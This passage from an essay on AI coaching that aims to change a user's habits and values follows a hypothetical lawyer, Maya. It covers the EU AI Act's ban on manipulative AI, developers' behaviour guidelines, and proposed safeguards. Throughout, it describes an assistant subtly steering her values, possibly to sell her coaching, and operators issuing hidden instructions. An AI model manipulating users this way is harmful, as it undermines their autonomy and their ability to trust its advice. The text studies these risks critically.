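The assistant can also influence many people in the same way. If Maya's sister gives bad advice, only Maya takes it, and other people's sisters say different things. If the assistant suggests to every tired lawyer in the country that she cares too much about promotion, the effect on each may be small but the effect on the profession large. Buijsman and colleagues add that ChatGPT's answers tend to match American norms and values, so people elsewhere are especially likely to pick up values that don't fit who they are.

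One advantage of scale is that a company could compare thousands of logs and discover that its assistant had been making the same suggestion to everyone, a check nobody could run on the advice of sisters. But scale can also make it harder for Maya to find an independent opinion. In June she shows the December log to a friend at another firm and asks whether she really did care too much about promotion. The friend says yes, obviously, and that she used to be the same. She doesn't mention, and may not remember, that an assistant of the same make suggested the same thing to her in the autumn.

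## What rules and safeguards could make the authorization sound?

Maya's friend at the other firm can't give her an independent opinion if it came from the same make of assistant. Rules for the companies behind assistants might protect Maya where her friends can't. Her January permission is sound only if she understood what she was permitting, the request had some support that didn't come from the assistant, and she can take the permission back. The law mostly concerns how a company obtained her permission, and leaves much of the rest to developers and to Maya.

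### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The 2021 draft covered only subliminal techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that amendments from the European Parliament led to a wider ban, which also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list four conditions for this ban, Article 5(1)(a), and all four have to hold:

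1. Somebody puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort a person's behavior materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, and she decides something she otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The result causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

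The European Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, either from its training data or because those techniques earn better ratings from the people whose feedback trains it. A company also can't always defend itself by showing that users knew about a technique. Under *Recital 29*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, the ban covers techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist.

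Article 5(1)(a) has no exception for people who asked to be influenced. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a clause from an earlier draft that exempted systems for approved therapeutic purposes if users had given specific informed consent. A commentary from the OECD describes this clause as part of the law's final draft, but the adopted article doesn't contain it. Under *Recital 29*, the prohibition doesn't affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease, if it meets medical standards such as explicit consent. Maya is healthy and her coach isn't a clinician, so this doesn't cover her.

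Her request still matters, because the European Commission treats consent as part of what separates persuasion from manipulation. A person who knows about an influence can freely choose it. For example, the Commission doesn't consider an AI system manipulative for using subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language faster, if the system is transparent and users freely agree to it. Maya's request therefore helps the company only to the extent that she knew what she was requesting. Under the Commission's definition of an informed decision, she would need to know her options, their risks and benefits, and how the system might affect her behavior. Her request, "Help me care less about promotion," doesn't show that she knew any of this.

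The table gives the likely answers for three versions of Maya's coach.

| What an authority would have to find | Open Friday talks | Hidden inbox filter and warmer praise | Remarks in December meant to make her sign up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | No | Probably, since diverting attention from other content is one of the Commission's examples | Probably, if the assistant hid its aim or picked moments when she was low |
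| An impaired decision that she wouldn't otherwise have made | No | Possibly, if she stays in the coaching because of a false picture | Possibly, and the decision is the request itself |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless her health or income suffers badly | Unlikely, unless her health or income suffers badly |

The requirement of significant harm would keep most coaches outside the ban. The European Commission discusses a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people toward quitting smoking, and thinks the ban doesn't apply because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Nearly everyone agrees that quitting is good for a smoker, so it hardly matters whether we judge by the smoker's preferences before or after the coaching. It matters more when the coaching changes someone's ambition. Suppose Maya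 withdraws from the promotion round and forgoes $100,000 a year. She would have called that a serious loss in January, but in June she doesn't mind it. The Commission counts physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and looks for objective and observable effects. An authority might therefore consider the lost income, but it would have trouble counting the loss of a value as a harm in itself.

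The December remarks are the clearest case where Maya's request can't excuse the company. If the company used them to sell her the coaching, it distorted her decision to request it. An authority would need less proof of influence than Maya does, because it can ask whether a technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average person in the targeted group, a test that the Commission adapts from consumer law. An experiment in which the company withheld the suggestion from some lawyers couldn't settle Maya's case, but it would give an authority good evidence that the suggestion changes people's decisions. The authority would still have to show a manipulative technique and significant harm.

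European consumer law may suit Maya better, because its ban on misleading and aggressive commercial practices doesn't require significant harm. The European Commission says that, according to the EU's Court of Justice, even accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision. If a company sold Maya a subscription by showing her only her worst weeks, she might have a case. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court can settle what the AI Act's ban means.

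### What developers ask of their models

Where the law doesn't reach, an AI coach's conduct depends largely on the company that trained the model. Anthropic trains Claude using *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, though it can voice concerns, and should consider their long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. The document lists flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation among the things people often see as corrosive. It accepts reliance on Claude, provided the person would endorse that reliance on reflection.

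These principles don't settle what the assistant should do when Maya's June request contradicts her January instruction. Telling the assistant to refuse her and telling it to let her go were both decisions about her own life, so respect for such decisions supports both. Asking what she would endorse on reflection helps with the Tuesday message, but much less with value coaching, because the coaching changes the person who does the reflecting.

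Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules, because rules often fail in situations that nobody anticipated. But it favors clear rules where judgment may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would give people a reason to manipulate the model. Maya has such a reason at 9:40 p.m., so the lock on her work account is a good candidate for a fixed rule that names its exceptions in advance.

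Anthropic also wants Claude to comply if the company genuinely asks it to pause or to stop an action. It argues that stopping is rarely harmful and that the ability to stop a model is an important safety mechanism. This argument concerns Anthropic's own oversight of Claude, but it applies at least as well to a stop request from someone whose values the model is changing.

Maya may not be the only one giving the assistant instructions. Claude typically gives operators, Anthropic's term for businesses that build products on Claude, somewhat more trust than users. Within limits, operators can restrict what users may change, and users may not see the operators' instructions. If Maya's firm licensed the assistant, the firm could instruct it to encourage rest during promotion rounds, and she might never find out. Claude should be warier of instructions that could do more harm, but concern for tired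 lawyers would sound like a legitimate business reason.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behavior. Developers can revise such documents, and Anthropic expects its own to change in important ways. The model that enforces Maya's instruction in June may follow different principles from the model that accepted it in January. She would be safer if she wrote the terms of release into the instruction herself.

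In *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, Michael Schrage of MIT's business school builds on Schelling's work to argue that an AI agent by default sides with whichever of a person's selves is typing. He suggests giving the agent a charter, or set of standing instructions. In his example, a chief financial officer tells an agent not to treat the latest instruction as automatically superior to commitments the officer made deliberately, but keeps the right to reverse those commitments. If the officer then orders it at eleven at night to approve a contract renewal that breaks an agreed limit, the agent records the conflict, shows the earlier commitment, and asks what has changed, without obeying or refusing the order.

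With a charter like this, Maya could leave the arrangement, but she would have to notice that she was leaving it. The charter is weaker than the Ulysses contract she asked for in January, and it suits value coaching better. Schrage hasn't tested his proposed design on users. He concedes that people may not want it, and that agents that simply do things may win the market.

### Steering her or asking her questions

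A charter covers what happens when Maya changes her mind, but not how the coach talks to her in the meantime. Sunstein defends what he calls choice engines, AI systems that steer people toward better decisions while leaving every option open. According to *Brave New Nudge*, a Cosmos Institute essay critical of him, he starts from the argument that people should choose for themselves because they know their own circumstances best. An AI system might come to know a person's biases and gaps in knowledge better than she does, and could then steer her toward what she would choose with adequate information and no such biases. Sunstein recognizes that designers may be manipulative or self-interested, and calls for regulation.

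Habit coaching fits this idea well. Maya wants to leave at half past six but gives too much weight to the task in front of her, so the assistant can make leaving the default. For her second request, the engine would first need to determine whether her ambition is a bias or a value. The Cosmos Institute's critic objects that the engine would end up deciding this itself. Maya would experience its picture of her as her own better judgment, and each recommendation she accepted would bring her closer to that picture, a process the critic calls constitutional drift. This objection is strongest against value coaching, where Maya has no settled wish for the engine to serve.

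The critic also expects people who leave judging to a machine to lose the ability to judge, and cites a study of high school students. Those who used ChatGPT did 48% better on practice assignments but 17% worse on exams they took without it. This is evidence that people can fail to learn a skill when a system does the work for them. It is weaker evidence that Maya would lose the ability to decide whether a career is worth what she gives up for it, because she has practiced that for years and it can't be scored like an exam.

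Sunstein also argues that some steering is inevitable because every choice comes in some arrangement that affects it. Philipp Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, disputes this in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025). He points out that researchers have to work hard to find framings that reliably change what people choose. He cites an analysis that found no evidence for nudges after it corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. He also warns that personalized nudges are harder to hold to account. If the assistant warns Maya about ambition and never warns her colleagues, they can't discuss whether the warnings are fair.

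Koralus doubts that anyone would privately buy an agent that gave them unwelcome warnings. Yet some smokers in the Philippines staked their own money on passing a nicotine test, and Maya asked for something similar. Steering that a person orders for herself is easier to defend than steering by a government, but it still needs the safeguards against hidden methods, since she may not know what she ordered.

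Koralus proposes that AI agents ask questions, as a good philosophy tutor does, instead of steering people. The tutor makes sure the student faces the main questions before she settles on a view, but doesn't try to convert her, and she may never learn what the tutor thinks. Koralus argues that a change of view prompted by a question can be a person's own, whoever raised the question, if the question helps her reach a judgment that would hold up against the other questions she ought to consider. He calls this state erotetic equilibrium ("erotetic" means "to do with questions").

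By this standard, the assistant could have raised the subject in December without spoiling Maya's request. It could have asked what she hoped promotion would bring, rather than telling her that she cared too much. It would also have had to ask whether a second associate would solve the problem and what she would miss if she gave up. Asking only about missed dinners wouldn't have met the standard. Koralus makes a similar point about a food delivery app that shows a hurried customer the day's most popular dishes. The app only passes on information, but the customer may order out of fear of missing something and ignore criteria that matter more to him.

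Users can't easily tell which kind of questioner they have. In a 2026 lecture from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Koralus said that no fixed sequence of questions distinguishes a philosopher from a sophist. The difference lies in the aim of the conversation, which Maya can't determine from a transcript. Koralus also wondered whether an AI system would need significant autonomy to seek the truth with her. If so, it would be harder for anyone to guarantee its aim.

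A coach that only asked questions couldn't promise Maya the result she wants. Koralus accepts that a tutor and a student can both think carefully and still disagree. Maya might likewise answer every question well and still want to be a partner. She would have learned something about herself without getting the change she asked for.

### Before she signs

In their study of AI assistants, Gabriel and colleagues propose shared decision-making between the assistant and the user. In medicine, this means the doctor contributes knowledge of the treatments, the patient contributes knowledge of what matters to her, and they decide together. Maya's assistant would explain what coaching might achieve and what she might lose by it, and hear what she wanted from her life, before recommending anything. That would be much better than acting on a one-line request. But by January Maya was already describing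 her life in the assistant's words, so what she told it might partly come from the assistant.

**Separating the adviser from the coach** addresses the company's interest in Maya's answer. One system could help her decide whether she wants to be less ambitious, and another company's system could do the coaching if she says yes, so the adviser would gain nothing from recommending it. Schrage suggests an adversarial agent that argues against the conclusions a person's records seem to support, because whoever interprets the records has a motive to flatter themselves. Neither arrangement gives Maya a fully independent opinion if developers trained both systems in similar ways. A separate adviser also knows less about her, and if she forwards the assistant's summary of her year, the adviser loses much of its independence.

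**A waiting period** protects Maya from acting on a mood or on the lingering influence of a conversation. It might have to be long, since the shifts in moral judgment that Teng and colleagues measured hadn't faded after two weeks. The assistant would also have to leave the subject alone while Maya waited, or it would have more time to persuade her. Waiting wouldn't help if the assistant had already made her lastingly unhappy with her life. And someone who has thought about the change for years shouldn't need another six months. Maya could start on her evenings at home immediately and wait only for the value coaching.

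**A human witness** gives the request support that doesn't come from the assistant. Maya could tell someone who has known her for years, in her own words, why she wants to change, and let them write it down. The witness might remember that she said the same thing in October, or that she never said anything like it before Christmas. Later, the witness can notice changes that Maya has stopped noticing.

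Witnesses have their own interests, though. Maya's sister would like to see more of her, and a colleague may be competing for the same partnership. An old friend with no stake would be a better choice, but may use the same assistant. Maya also gives up some privacy, because she has to tell the witness about doubts she might have admitted only to a machine. She can limit this by sharing her reasons but not her conversations with the assistant.

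### While the coaching runs

**A readable record of influence** would help Maya see how the assistant was changing her. The December log helped only because she went looking for it in June. The assistant could instead send her a monthly page listing what it had tried to change, which methods it had used, how often it had raised promotion unprompted, and what instructions her firm had given it. She could then object while she still had some of her old reasons for objecting. The page might also help the company, because the European Commission encourages providers to disclose how their systems work and give users control, as signs of persuasion rather than manipulation.

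Maya would still have to trust whoever writes the page. An assistant that misleads her in conversation could mislead her in its summary, so an outside auditor would need to be able to compare the summary with the conversations. A record of what the assistant raised also can't show everything it left out, such as the option of asking for a second associate. Her firm might want to read the page too. Schrage would let an employer check that an employee has a charter, that she agreed to it and that departures from it are visible, but not dictate what it says. Koralus would go further, because he thinks systems that take part in a person's private thinking need privacy fit for freedom of thought, and that users should control how these systems work.

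**Delayed release** deals with the Tuesday message. People already bind themselves by having a friend set the passcode for a phone's app limit, but the friend has to be reachable. The assistant always is, so it could ask Maya again on Saturday. In Schrage's variation, which he calls Reflective Escrow, the agent completes the task but holds the result until the person submits a revised instruction that shows a changed understanding of the task, not just new wording. Maya's assistant could draft the brief overnight and hand it over once she had explained what was different about this hearing, so she would lose little by going home.

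The contract needs to include exceptions for urgent cases from the start. The assistant would also have to judge whether Maya's explanation reflects a real change or is just a well-written excuse, which a lawyer can easily produce. Schrage asks people to name a change in an assumption, a success criterion, a constraint or a trade-off. Maya should add a fifth option, that she now cares about different things, because otherwise the assistant couldn't record the most important reason for releasing her from the contract. She should be able to stop the value coaching immediately, because coaching during a delay could weaken her objection.

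### When the term is up

**An expiry date** keeps an old permission from continuing just because nobody cancelled it. Maya's contract might lapse after eight weeks unless she asks to renew it. Expiry works best for the lock, because after eight weeks she knows what her evenings are like and the lock hasn't much changed how she judges them. It is a weaker check on value coaching, because coaching that works will probably leave her glad to renew it. Short terms can also end useful arrangements at a bad moment, such as the first busy week after a holiday.

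**A periodic review without the AI** is meant to catch a change that is successful but unwelcome. In January, before the coaching begins, Maya would list what should make her stop, such as losing interest in difficult points of law, and give the list to her witness. At each review she would go a few weeks without the coach, then go through the list with the witness. The coaching may have changed what she thinks of the list but not what it says, so if she says in June that the law was never very interesting, the witness can read her own words back to her.

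A break can't turn Maya back into the person who wrote the list, and some of its items may have come from the assistant in the first place. The list also favors her January views, though she may have good reasons to disagree with them in June. So the witness should treat a crossed line only as a reason to pause the coaching and ask her what happened. The first review should come early, perhaps after six weeks. By then the coaching may have begun to work, but she is more likely to still mind what she is losing than she would be later.
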